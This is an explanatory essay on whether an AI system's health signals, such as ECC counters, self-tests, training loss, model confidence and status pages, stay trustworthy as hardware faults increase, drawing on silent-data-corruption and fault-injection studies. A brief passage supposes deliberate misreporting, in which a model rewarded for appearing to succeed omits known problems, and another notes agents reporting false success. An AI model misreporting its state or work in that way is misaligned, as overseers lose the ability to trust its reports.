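# Whether an AI system's own diagnostics can be trusted when its error rate is rising

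## What an AI system's health reports measure

An AI system's health reports are the signals its operators receive about its condition. They include error counters on the chips, the curves engineers watch during training, the confidence a model attaches to an answer and the status page a provider publishes for its customers. At ByteDance, some of the graphics processors (GPUs) that train the company's language models returned wrong results. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in their exceptions, performance counters or status registers.

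Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes or stores a wrong value without raising an error signal. It is the simplest example of a wider problem with health reports, which all measure only part of a system's health.

### Faults, errors and failures

In everyday language, "fault", "error" and "failure" mean nearly the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual technical definitions. In slightly simplified form, a fault is a defect in a component, an error is the wrong internal value that the defect produces, and a failure is wrong behaviour that a user can see. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, and the resulting error stays latent until something detects it. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never needs it.

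*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook traced missing files to a processor fault. A data pipeline stored files in compressed form and decompressed them on request. Before decompressing a file, it calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the result was zero. Occasionally, files that were not empty went missing from the output, and the application that needed them reported data loss. After a long search, the engineers narrowed the problem to one machine, then to core 59 of its processor, then to a single type of calculation. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, core 59 always returned 0 instead of 156. For 1.1 to the power 52, it correctly returned 142.

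The defect in core 59 was the fault, the 0 was the error and the missing file was the failure. The core could do other work correctly despite the defect, and the machine's system and kernel logs showed no sign of a problem. How long a fault like this stays hidden depends on how often the workload supplies the values that trigger it. That frequency varies widely. When Zheng and colleagues re-ran the suspect computations on ByteDance's defective GPUs, some went wrong every time and others about once in a hundred million runs.

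### Reports from the hardware

The lowest-level reports come from memory checks. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data. When the chip reads the data back, it recalculates those bits, repairs small discrepancies and adds one to a counter. Dixit and colleagues cite a thousandfold reduction in on-chip memory errors from ECC. But the check only compares what came out of memory with what went in. If the arithmetic unit produces a wrong product, the memory stores it with valid check bits. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the ECC error count and the actual corruptions, and nothing unusual in clock speeds or temperatures.

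Self-tests check the arithmetic more directly. A vendor's diagnostic tool, or a stress program such as GPU-Burn, runs calculations on the chip and checks the results. A pass means the chip was right on the test's inputs, using the circuits the test exercises, at the temperature and voltage during the test. One of the ByteDance GPUs got matrix multiplication wrong in one common number format (32-bit floating point on its general-purpose cores) but right in the five other formats the researchers tried, so a test in any of those five would have passed it.

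Time also limits testing. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that chip makers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical. After installation, Meta (Facebook's parent company) runs one set of directed tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and a lighter set alongside normal work that covers the fleet in days. Some chips start to miscalculate only after months of use, so a chip that passed its last test may have become faulty since. Most of these tests also check for wrong answers, not slow ones. *GUARD*, a paper on managing large training clusters, describes how stress tests often miss machines that compute correctly but delay all the others.

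A heartbeat is a periodic signal that a process is running. A monitor elsewhere raises an alarm when the signal fails to arrive. This catches what Avižienis and colleagues call a halt failure, where the service stops, but not a content failure, where the service keeps running and delivers the wrong thing. Hardware errors don't always crash or hang software at once, although Mitra and colleagues note that large distributed systems are often designed as if they did. An error that leaves the software running can cause gray failure, in which a system's users experience a failure while its own failure detector reports it as healthy.

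### Reports from training

During training, engineers watch two numbers above all. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training data. For a language model it is usually the average, over the *N* tokens (word fragments) in a batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token)

The gradient is the list of adjustments that would reduce the loss, one for each of the model's parameters. The gradient norm is the length of that list treated as a vector, √(Σ gⱼ²). The loss and the gradient norm each combine a vast number of values into one, so if a chip gets a few of those values slightly wrong, the result may not change enough for anyone to notice.

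Meta describes how one chip's error can spread through a training run. In synchronous training, thousands of chips exchange gradients at every step. If one chip sends a value that is wrong but within the normal range, the rest of the cluster uses it as if it were right. The run then appears to progress without the model improving, and the effects can take weeks or months to show. A sudden jump in the loss isn't a reliable sign of bad hardware either, since it may come as easily from a software bug or unstable training settings.

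Most training and serving software also has an alarm for invalid numbers. Floating-point arithmetic has special values for results that are undefined (NaN, "not a number") or too large to represent (Inf), and the software can stop when one appears. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show both how well this alarm can work and how it misses faults. They gave faulty GPUs sums whose correct answers had to be whole numbers. In one case the answer was 405,760 and the GPU returned 405,613.25, which is off by about 0.04%. A NaN check won't catch this error because the result is still a valid number.

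Yet when the same team ran an entire language model on one class of faulty GPU, the alarm went off for all 220 requests. In an earlier series on another class, it went off for 240 requests. No runs completed in either case. The alarm can therefore be useful on defective hardware, but it detects only errors that grow into invalid values.

### Reports from the model and its provider

A model's confidence can take two forms: the probability it computes for an answer, or a figure it writes out in words ("I am 90% sure"). The computed kind comes from a formula called softmax, which turns the model's raw scores *z* into probabilities:

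pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities gives positive numbers that add up to one for any finite scores, including scores shifted by a fault. Confidence measures how strongly the model's current calculation favours one answer over the alternatives. Developers can check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence should be correct. But this check applies to a particular set of questions and to the model as it was when tested, so the result may not hold if the model has since degraded.

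A model can also describe its own state, such as by answering "yes" when a user asks whether it is working normally. Unless the developers include hardware counters or logs in the model's input, the answer has no direct connection to them. The model generates it as it does any other text, from its training and the conversation so far. Experiments are needed to determine whether such descriptions draw on anything inside the model.

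An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. It typically ends its work by reporting that the task is done. The agent bases this report on its reading of the history it can see, so the files, bookings or database entries may not be as it describes them. If they are not, the report is a false success.

Faulty hardware can also change the work behind an answer while the answer stays right. Yi and colleagues gave agents on healthy hardware two versions of the same search scores, one correct and one from a faulty GPU, and asked them to judge scientific claims. For one claim about cell death, the agent reached the correct verdict, "supported", with both versions. But it cited sentences on different topics in the two runs, and neither sentence supported the claim. Checking only the verdict would have revealed no problem in either run. This evidence is limited,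 because repeatable changes appeared for only two claims, and the researchers had picked cases where the faulty scores changed the search results. In a group chosen without that filter, faulty scores changed the agent's citations no more often than repeating the run did.

In an internal evaluation, a provider runs a set of test questions against its model and averages the results across whichever servers handled them. This average can hide a severe problem that affects only a few requests. Suppose that 2% of requests go to bad servers, where accuracy falls from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy then drops by one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a single run would probably not reveal the drop.

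A public status page is usually even cruder. It tends to show whether the service responds, how quickly, and how many requests it rejects, so a fluent wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success. Often a person also has to decide to post an incident before it appears on the page.

### Coverage, false all-clears and false alarms

Any of these reports can be right or wrong in two ways.

| | System is faulty | System is sound |
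|---|---|---|
| **Report of a fault** | A: detected fault | B: false alarm |
| **Report of normal operation** | C: false all-clear | D: correct all-clear |

Coverage is the share of actual faults that a diagnostic detects, A / (A + C). Other fields call it recall or sensitivity. The false alarm rate is B / (B + D). A useful diagnostic needs high coverage and a low false alarm rate, since a test that flags every machine has 100% coverage but can't distinguish faulty machines from healthy ones.

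Zheng and colleagues report coverage of 30% for the vendor's diagnostic tool, 20% for GPU-Burn and 25% for watching the loss and gradient norm. They don't give the denominator, but every percentage in their comparison corresponds to a whole number of GPUs out of 40, the number of defective GPUs their own system had found. If 40 is right, the vendor's tool caught 12 defective GPUs and passed the other 28. True coverage may be lower, because the total leaves out any defective GPU that no method caught. The comparison also has no figures for sound GPUs, so the right-hand column of the table is empty.

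Filling in the table requires ground truth, which is the system's actual state as established by a method that does not use the report being tested. For chips, the standard method is replay, in which engineers rerun the same computation on other hardware and compare the results. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2026), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, did this with whole training workloads, measuring how far runs on defective machines departed from runs on healthy ones. Replay needs care because healthy chips can also produce different results if they add numbers in a different order or round them differently.

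The ground truth for an agent's task is the state of the files or database after the agent finishes. A model's answer to an open question may have no agreed ground truth. Avižienis and colleagues concede that even in conventional computing, failures "can be subjective and disputable".

### What it means to trust a report

The question of whether the diagnostics can be trusted combines three questions that can have different answers for the same system: whether the reported level is right, whether the reported trend is right, and whether an alarm is more informative than the absence of one.

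A monitor that catches 25 of the 100 errors a cluster makes each day understates the total by a factor of four. If errors rise to 400 a day and the monitor still catches a quarter, its count rises to 100 and the trend is right, which may be all an operator needs. But if the additional errors are of a kind the monitor cannot detect, its count stays at 25 while the actual number quadruples. ByteDance's GPUs come close to the second case. Zheng and colleagues report that once a GPU starts to corrupt data, its error rate typically climbs, while the ECC count is unrelated to the corruption.

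An alarm can be trustworthy even when the reported level and trend are not. ByteDance, for example, sends a GPU that fails the vendor's diagnostic straight to repair. If a suspect GPU passes, the company does not rely on that result and repeatedly replays the work that raised suspicion.

All the cases so far are honest misses, where the check had no way of registering the fault. In deliberate misreporting, whoever or whatever writes the report has access to information that something is wrong, but omits or contradicts it because a good report brings some advantage. An ECC counter cannot do this unless somebody tampers with it, but a provider can, and in principle so can a model whose training rewarded it for appearing to succeed. A better sensor reduces honest misses, but it won't help much with deliberate misreporting if the party with the incentive still controls what goes into the report.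 Most of the available evidence concerns honest misses.

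## How much an all-clear is worth as faults increase

A pass on a diagnostic test is less reassuring for a GPU already under suspicion than for one picked at random, because most GPUs are sound. How far a pass can be trusted depends on both the test and how common faults are among the GPUs tested, so it can become less trustworthy as faults become more common, even if the test stays the same.

### The probability of a fault after a pass

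Let p be the share of units that are faulty, c the test's coverage and s the share of sound units that pass. The units that pass are a mixture of faulty units that the test missed, which make up p(1 − c) of the total, and sound units, which make up (1 − p)s. The probability that a unit is faulty, given that it passed, is therefore:

P(fault | pass) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s]

All the other units raise an alarm, rightly or wrongly:

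alarm rate = pc + (1 − p)(1 − s)

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and a test that passes 99% of sound ones. If 1% of the chips are faulty and coverage is 90%, the test catches 90 of the 100 faulty chips and passes the other 10. It also passes 9,801 of the 9,900 sound chips. So 10 of the 9,811 chips that pass, or about 0.1%, are faulty. The table compares this with a fleet in which 30% of the chips are faulty, at three levels of coverage.

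| Faulty chips | Coverage | Chips that raise an alarm | Passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 90% | 28% | 4% |
| 30% | 25% | 8% | 25% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.7% | 30% |

If coverage stays at 90%, a pass is about forty times as likely to be false as before, but the operator gets ample warning because more than a quarter of the fleet raises an alarm. The alarms also become more believable, since only about one in forty is now false, compared with about half when 1% of the chips were faulty.

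If coverage drops to 25%, a quarter of all passes are false and the alarm rate is only 8%. If coverage drops to zero, every alarm is false, and there are fewer false alarms than before because fewer chips are sound. The alarm rate then falls from 1.9% to 0.7% while faults rise thirtyfold, so an operator who watched only the alarms would conclude that the fleet had improved. At about 4% coverage, the alarm rate would stay at 1.9%.

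An operator can therefore infer a trend in faults from a trend in alarms only if coverage stays constant. Ignoring false alarms, the alarm rate is p × c, so if faults double and coverage halves, the alarm rate doesn't change.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − c)/s, whatever the odds were before. At 90% coverage that factor is about 0.1, so a pass cuts the odds tenfold. At 25% it is 0.76, so a pass cuts them by only about a quarter. At zero coverage it is 1.01, so a pass makes a fault very slightly more likely. A pass lowers the odds of a fault only if coverage exceeds the false alarm rate.

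Doctors deal with the same effect. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives figures for a questionnaire that identifies at-risk drinkers. When the share of at-risk drinkers in the population rises from 10% to 20%, their share among people who test negative rises from 2% to 4%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states the general rule that a negative result becomes less reassuring as a disease becomes more common. It treats the test's sensitivity, or coverage, as stable for practical purposes, which is the assumption most in doubt when a machine is breaking down.

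### Estimating faults from alarms

An operator who knows c and s can rearrange the alarm formula to estimate the share of faulty units from the alarm rate a:

p = (a + s − 1) / (c + s − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) uses it to convert the share of people who test positive into an estimate of the share who have antibodies to the virus.

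The estimate is accurate only if the coverage figure is. In the fleet with 30% faulty chips and 25% coverage, 8.2% of chips raise an alarm. An operator who knows that coverage has dropped to 25% correctly estimates that 30% of chips are faulty, but one who still believes it is 90% estimates 8%.

In the zero-coverage fleet, the alarm rate of 0.7% is below the 1% false alarm rate of a perfectly sound fleet, so an operator who assumes 90% coverage would estimate a fault rate of about −0.3%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists negative estimates among the method's known limitations. One remedy is to replace them with zero, but here that would mean reporting no faults in a fleet with 3,000 faulty chips.

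Researchers who study AI systems have begun to use the same correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. The study then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this assumes the rates are the same across the whole set. That assumption may be reasonable for a fixed collection of reviews, but it is harder to defend for a system whose error rate is rising, because the coverage was measured when the faults were different.

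*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that monitored customer-transaction agents in live use and caught about 20% of the kinds of defect present. If such a monitor reports defects in 10% of cases, the formula puts the true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the false alarm rate. The paper calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration, because the 20% is a share of the kinds of defect, while the formula uses the share of individual defective cases caught. It also concludes that a near-zero alarm rate is uninformative about how common defects are. This follows if the monitor never catches some kinds of defect, because those may be the only ones occurring. It would not follow if the monitor had the same 20% chance of catching each defect, since widespread defects would then produce plenty of alarms.

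### Why coverage falls

Coverage can fall because the diagnostic runs on the faulty part. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, observed that a test's validity often depends on another part of the same system working properly. Nikolova (1991), in *System-Level Hybrid Fault Diagnosability with General Test Invalidation*, gives the example of a fault in the part that compares a unit's answer with the expected one. The test may then return the same result whatever the unit's condition, and if that result is a pass, coverage is zero.

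As faults become more common, one is more likely to affect the test itself. Suppose a test relies on five other components, and a fault in any of them makes it pass everything. If each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, all five work 95% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, all five work only 17% of the time. A test that catches 90% of faults when all five work would catch 86% overall in the first case and 15% in the second. This calculation treats the faults as independent. The test would catch even fewer if one cause, such as overheating, tended to disable both the tested part and the test.

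A sound test can also miss a fault because it does not exercise the failing path. Facebook's faulty core, for example, would have passed a test that computed only 1.1 to the power 52. Timing also matters if a fault is intermittent, meaning it comes and goes. *Intermittent/Transient Faults in Computer Systems* (Masson, 1980) describes a unit that shifts between several kinds of error and normal operation during a test. The test may include an input that would expose each kind of error, but the unit may be in a different state when that input arrives.

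This sort of miss becomes more common if ageing hardware develops faults that the test's designers did not anticipate. Repairs have a similar effect because they remove only the faults the test can find, so the faults it cannot find make up a growing share of those that remain.

The error may also disappear in averaging or later processing before it reaches the report. Suppose a monitor flags any machine that logs more than three times the fleet's average number of errors. Sound machines log one error a day and faulty machines log ten. With 1% of machines faulty, the average is 1.09 and the threshold is about 3.3, so the monitor flags every faulty machine. With 30% faulty, the average is 3.7 and the threshold is 11.1, so it flags none. Coverage falls from 100% to zero because the faulty machines raise the average they are compared with. A fixed threshold would avoid this but might raise false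 alarms whenever the workload changes.

Later processing can also make a wrong value look normal, as softmax does when it turns scores shifted by a fault into valid probabilities.

Coverage could also rise. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a medical example. If a disease becomes more common because the whole population's measurements have shifted, a test with a fixed threshold detects a larger share of cases. Chips that go from occasional to constant errors might likewise become easier to detect.

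Automatic retries can also make failures more visible as they become more common. Suppose a service tries each request up to three times and records a failure only if all three attempts fail, with each attempt failing independently. If 1% of attempts fail, it records one failure per million requests. If 30% fail, it records 27,000 per million. Recorded failures are useful as a warning once faults are this common, but they show almost nothing while faults are rare, and they exaggerate the trend by turning a thirtyfold rise into a 27,000-fold one.

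### Faults that build up between tests

Most operators test repeatedly, so what happens to missed faults matters as much as their number. Suppose a fleet develops 10 new faults a month, and at the end of each month the operator runs a test with 40% coverage and repairs whatever it finds.

If the test misses faults at random, each missed fault has another 40% chance of being detected the next month. If U undetected faults remain from the previous month and 10 new ones arrive, 0.6 × (U + 10) remain after the next test. Starting from zero, the number of undetected faults rises to 6, then 9.6, then 11.8, and levels off at 15. Alarms rise from 4 in the first month to 10 a month, matching the rate of new faults. A mediocre test is tolerable under these conditions because repeating it makes up for its low coverage.

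If the test always misses the same kinds of fault, it finds 4 of each month's 10 new faults and never finds the other 6. Alarms stay at 4 a month while the hidden faults accumulate. Just before the twelfth test, the fleet contains 76 faults. The test finds 4 of them and leaves 72 hidden. The share of existing faults it detects has dropped from 40% to about 5%, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

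The operator cannot tell this from the alarm count. A perfect test would also produce 4 alarms a month in a fleet that developed 4 new faults a month, and it would leave no faults hidden. To distinguish the two cases, the operator needs to use a different method to examine some of the units that passed.

Engineers who design safety equipment plan for this kind of accumulation. They periodically run a proof test on equipment that normally stands idle, such as an emergency shutdown system. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split the rate of dangerous faults into a rate for faults that the proof test can reveal and a rate for those it cannot. The latter faults may stay hidden for the system's whole life, unless an emergency requires the system to act or an overhaul renews it completely.

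### Units that test one another

Instead of relying on a faulty part to diagnose itself, a system can have its units test one another. In a paper whose journal version appeared in 1967, Preparata and colleagues worked out how many faults this method can identify. Engineers still call their scheme the PMC model, after the authors' initials.

Each test in the model returns either pass or fault. A sound tester is always right. A faulty tester may return either result regardless of the tested unit's condition, so its verdict is worthless. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) explains that a central entity outside the system collects all the results and tries to work out which units are faulty. The entity does not know in advance which testers to believe, but it knows that at most t units are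 faulty.

Three units, A, B and C, each test the other two, and at most one is faulty. If C is faulty, A and B pass each other and both report a fault in C. Two units that pass each other must be either both sound or both faulty, because a sound unit would have reported a fault in a faulty one. A and B cannot both be faulty, so both are sound and their reports about C are correct. The results of C's own tests do not affect this conclusion.

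Now suppose that up to two of the three units may be faulty. If B and C are both faulty, they may pass each other and report a fault in A, while A correctly reports faults in both of them. The same results could appear if A were the only faulty unit. Both explanations are within the limit of two faulty units, so it is impossible to tell from the results which is true.

Adding a fourth unit, D, does not solve the problem. If C and D are faulty, the tests can produce these results:

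| Tester | Result for A | Result for B | Result for C | Result for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | pass | fault | fault |
| **B** | pass | – | fault | fault |
| **C** | fault | fault | – | pass |
| **D** | fault | fault | pass | – |

The table would look the same if A and B were the faulty pair. A fifth unit resolves the ambiguity. If at most two units can be faulty, at least three are sound, and those three all pass one another. Any three units that all pass one another must include at least one sound unit, and if one is sound, all three are.

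The same argument works for any t. With 2t units, half may be faulty, and each half can pass its own members and report faults in the other. With 2t + 1 units, at least t + 1 are sound, and t + 1 units that all pass one another cannot all be faulty. Identifying up to t faulty units therefore takes at least 2t + 1 units. When t is 2, for example, three or four units are too few.

By this count, a fleet of 10,000 chips with 3,000 faulty ones is well within the limit, even though a self-test with zero coverage would pass all 3,000. But the limit is an assumption. Three faulty units out of five could pass one another and report faults in the two sound ones. An analyst who assumes at most two faults would then identify the sound units as faulty, and nothing in the results would show that the assumption was wrong.

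Preparata and colleagues also proved that at least t other units must test each unit. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty, leaving no reliable evidence about that unit. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these two conditions are enough, provided that no two units test each other. Identifying 3,000 faulty chips among 10,000 in one go would take at least 30 million tests.

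Replacing faulty units in stages requires far fewer tests per round than identifying them all at once. Preparata and colleagues considered a ring in which each unit tests only the next one. If two of five units in a ring are faulty, the results don't always identify both, but they always identify at least one. The operator replaces it and tests again. Identifying up to six faulty units at once takes at least 13 units and 78 tests. A ring of 17 units can handle the same number of faults with 17 tests per round, although it may need several rounds.

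### What the model assumes

Besides the limit on the number of faults, the PMC model assumes that a sound tester detects every fault and that faults are permanent, so a unit does not behave well during one test and badly during the next. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) adds that the links between units must be free of faults. Whatever reads the results must also work properly.

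Real chips often violate the assumptions about tests and faults. ByteDance's GPUs violated both, because standard tests missed most of the defective ones and some went wrong only rarely. *Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems* (Lee and Shin, 1994) cites experimental studies in which more than 80% of faults in real systems were transient or intermittent. Those studies are decades old, so the percentage may not apply to current GPUs.

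The model is too pessimistic in one respect. It allows two faulty units to pass each other every time, and the deadlock with four units depends on this. Nikolova compares it with a model in which a faulty unit always fails another faulty unit but may pass or fail a sound one. Only sound units can then pass each other, so two sound units are enough and the requirement falls from 2t + 1 to t + 2. This assumption may be realistic if each faulty unit has a different defect. If they share a design flaw that makes them produce the same wrong answer, they may well pass one another, and the higher requirement applies again.

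### Intermittent faults

Masson gives an example in which intermittent faults make the analysis much harder. Seven units each test three others, which gives 21 results. If three units are permanently faulty, the nine results from their tests can come out either way and the other twelve are fixed. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of results, and the three faulty units can be identified from any of them. If two of the three faults are intermittent, five results from fault-free units also become unpredictable. The number of possible sets rises to 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and about 95% of them are useless for diagnosis.

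Mallela and Masson, as Lee and Shin describe their work, settled for a weaker guarantee. If the number of intermittently faulty units stays within a limit, the analysis never identifies a sound unit as faulty, but it may miss some faulty ones. Nikolova found that when every unit tests every other and the tests run repeatedly, 2t + 1 units are still enough for a mixture of permanent and intermittent faults. In this scheme the diagnosis is never wrong, but it may be incomplete, because an intermittently faulty unit can go undetected for many rounds. Under these conditions, you can therefore trust a report of a fault but not an all-clear.

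Other researchers replaced the fixed limit with probabilities. *Fast diagnosis of multiprocessor systems with random faults* (Diks and Pelc, 1993) assumes that each unit is faulty with probability p and that a sound tester detects a fault with probability q on each attempt. Every unit in a group tests every other unit k times and reports a fault if any attempt finds one. The group then decides by majority.

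A tester can fail to report a faulty unit because the tester is itself faulty, which has probability p, or because it is sound but misses the fault in all k attempts. If a sound tester catches the fault with probability q on each attempt, the probability that it goes unreported is at most p + (1 − q)ᵏ. If this is below one half, most testers should report the fault, and the chance of a fully correct diagnosis approaches 100% as the system grows. With p = 30% and q = 90%, one attempt is enough, since 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. With q = 25%, at least six are needed, since five give 0.54 and six give 0.48. Ten would leave a safer margin, at 0.36. If half or more of the units are faulty, no number of attempts makes the diagnosis reliable.

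The total number of tests also has to grow faster than the system. Blough, Sullivan and Masson (1992) found in *Intermittent fault diagnosis in multiprocessor systems* that the total for a regular network of n units must grow at least in proportion to n log n.

These results assume that each attempt has an independent chance of catching the fault. The probabilistic methods treat different units' test results as statistically independent, which Lee and Shin list as a serious limitation. If every unit runs the same test and that test never triggers a particular fault, q is zero for that fault, and repeating the test or adding testers will produce only more passes.

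## Experiments that inject faults into model training

To calculate a diagnostic's coverage, you need to know how many faults occurred, and nobody knows that for a working cluster. Researchers therefore run fault-injection experiments, in which they corrupt chosen values at chosen moments of a training run and compare the result with an otherwise identical run that they left alone. Because they know when each error occurred, they can check whether it showed up in the training metrics.

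Other researchers train models on machines that have failed hardware tests and run the same work on healthy machines. They count the errors by comparing the results, though they can't control them.

### Why training tolerates small errors

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text and the software calculates the loss. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradient, which an optimiser then uses to update the model's parameters.

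Each batch is only a small sample of the training data, so even a fault-free machine computes only a rough estimate of the gradient. A slightly wrong value adds a little more noise, and later steps tend to correct for it. Training software usually also clips the gradient, scaling it down whenever its norm (overall size) exceeds a limit. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, accept this reasoning for occasional errors but doubt that it extends to permanent defects, which can cause errors repeatedly throughout a run.

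This tolerance is good for the model, but it also means that a normal loss is weak evidence of sound hardware.

### Flipping bits in matrix multiplications

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained models based on Meta's LLaMA design with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. Their tool flipped bits in an input just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restored them straight afterwards, so only the result of that calculation was wrong.

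The models used a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, seven for the digits and eight for the exponent, which sets the number's magnitude. In a first series of 1,000-step runs on the smallest model, flipping the sign bit or a digit bit had no noticeable effect on the loss, even with errors in one step out of ten. Flipping any of the top three exponent bits produced invalid numbers (NaN), and flipping either of the next two raised the loss.

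The effect also depended on where in the training step the error occurred. Errors in the forward pass sometimes caused small spikes in the loss that disappeared immediately, and the researchers could not tell these from those of normal training. Attention scores, which determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, were a clearer sign. Errors in one forward calculation pushed them as high as 3 × 10²⁰.

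Errors in the backward pass did more damage because they went straight into the parameter updates. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in a few runs it became infinite. Clipping fails when the norm is infinite. It multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the norm, which is then zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the optimiser continues in the direction of earlier steps. In a cluster, one faulty GPU might cancel the work of thousands of others this way, although the single-GPU experiments did not test that.

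When the team injected faults at eight bit positions in each of 15 calculations, the parameters always ended up different from those of the fault-free run, but in most cases the loss stayed close to normal.

They also repeated one of the more harmful errors at different rates, again over 1,000 steps. This table shows the loss on text held back from training, averaged over ten runs.

| Steps with an error | Loss after 1,000 steps |
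|---|---|
| None | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 |

The loss does respond to a rising error rate, but only once errors are frequent. Raising the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increased the loss by just 0.03. An engineer would probably miss that increase, because a real training run has no fault-free run to compare it with.

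### A detector for harmful updates

Altenbernd and colleagues then built a detector that watches the size of the parameter updates. For each group of parameters, it calculates the root mean square of the updates, and it keeps the largest result, R. It raises an alarm when R changes unusually fast from one step to the next:

ΔR > μ / (α √ΔG)

Here μ is the average change in R early in training, ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. A jump in the gradient norm therefore lowers the threshold. An infinite or invalid gradient norm also triggers an alarm. After any alarm, the software repeats the step.

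The researchers tested the detector over 10,000 steps, with errors that occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. Without the detector, the smallest model's final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and each error set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. With the detector, the loss returned to 3.50, and the two larger models recovered just as fully. The detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs.

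The test conditions favoured the detector. The team injected errors into the two calculations where errors did the most harm, and turned injection off when a step was repeated, although a real defect could spoil the repeat too. They also chose not to report recall, the share of injected errors the detector caught, because many of those errors had no visible effect on training. The detector is meant to catch harmful updates, so a run without alarms could still contain many hardware errors.

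In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this detector against simpler checks and their own method. They injected faults 813 times in 814 steps, flipping four random bits in each corrupted value. Light faults corrupted 10 values at a time and heavy faults 100,000. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in a fault-free run for a model with about a billion parameters.

| Protection | Light faults | Heavy faults |
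|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | Run failed |
| Alarm for loss spikes | 0.017 | 0.115 |
| Alarm for invalid numbers | 0.017 | 0.118 |
| Detector for harmful updates | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Xia and colleagues' method | Almost 0 | 0.001 |

The two simple alarms made no difference with light faults. The detector for harmful updates helped, but light faults left twice as much damage as heavy ones, presumably because the detector caught the heavy faults and missed many of the light ones. The detector also slowed training by 12%, compared with the 1% its designers had measured. Xia and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own product, so an independent test would be more convincing.

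One part of their own method compares the size of intermediate results across GPUs. They measured its coverage separately, using 48 light and 48 heavy faults in each of two models. In the billion-parameter model, it caught 17 of the light faults (35%) and 41 of the heavy ones (85%). In a smaller model, it caught 7 (15%) and 32 (67%). It raised no false alarms in 200 clean steps on either model. A monitor can therefore catch a larger share of errors as they grow in size, but it could still miss most of the errors if small ones become more frequent.

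A large spike in the loss doesn't necessarily mean lasting damage either. In tests on two smaller models, Xia and colleagues corrupted different parts of the forward pass. Errors in the queries and keys, which the model uses to calculate attention scores, had only a modest immediate effect on the loss but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts caused bigger spikes that faded. Altenbernd and colleagues had found that forward-pass errors did almost no lasting harm to the loss. The two results may differ because of scale, since Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time.

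### Training on defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's hardware tests with a healthy machine. They used a compiler that fixes the order of calculations, so healthy machines always produced identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from a hardware error.

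They first compared individual blocks of calculations. After each block, they overwrote the defective machine's results with the correct ones to stop errors from accumulating. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, but on most machines fewer than one in 10,000 were. Some of the wrong values were hundreds of times too large.

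Next, they let errors build up over a single training step and measured their effect on the gradient. In the worst case, the error was 5.1% as large as the true gradient. The gradient norm may change much less. If the error is at right angles to the true gradient, the norm grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.051²), or about 0.13%, which is too small to notice on a training chart.

In the final experiment, errors accumulated over 2,500 steps of training a model with about 8 billion parameters. The loss curves on all 15 machines were nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights (the model's parameters) drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine. On one machine, the weights were identical until about step 450 and then diverged quickly.

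Drift is not a good measure of the error rate either. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly triggers the drift by pushing training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss landscape then determines how fast the two paths separate.

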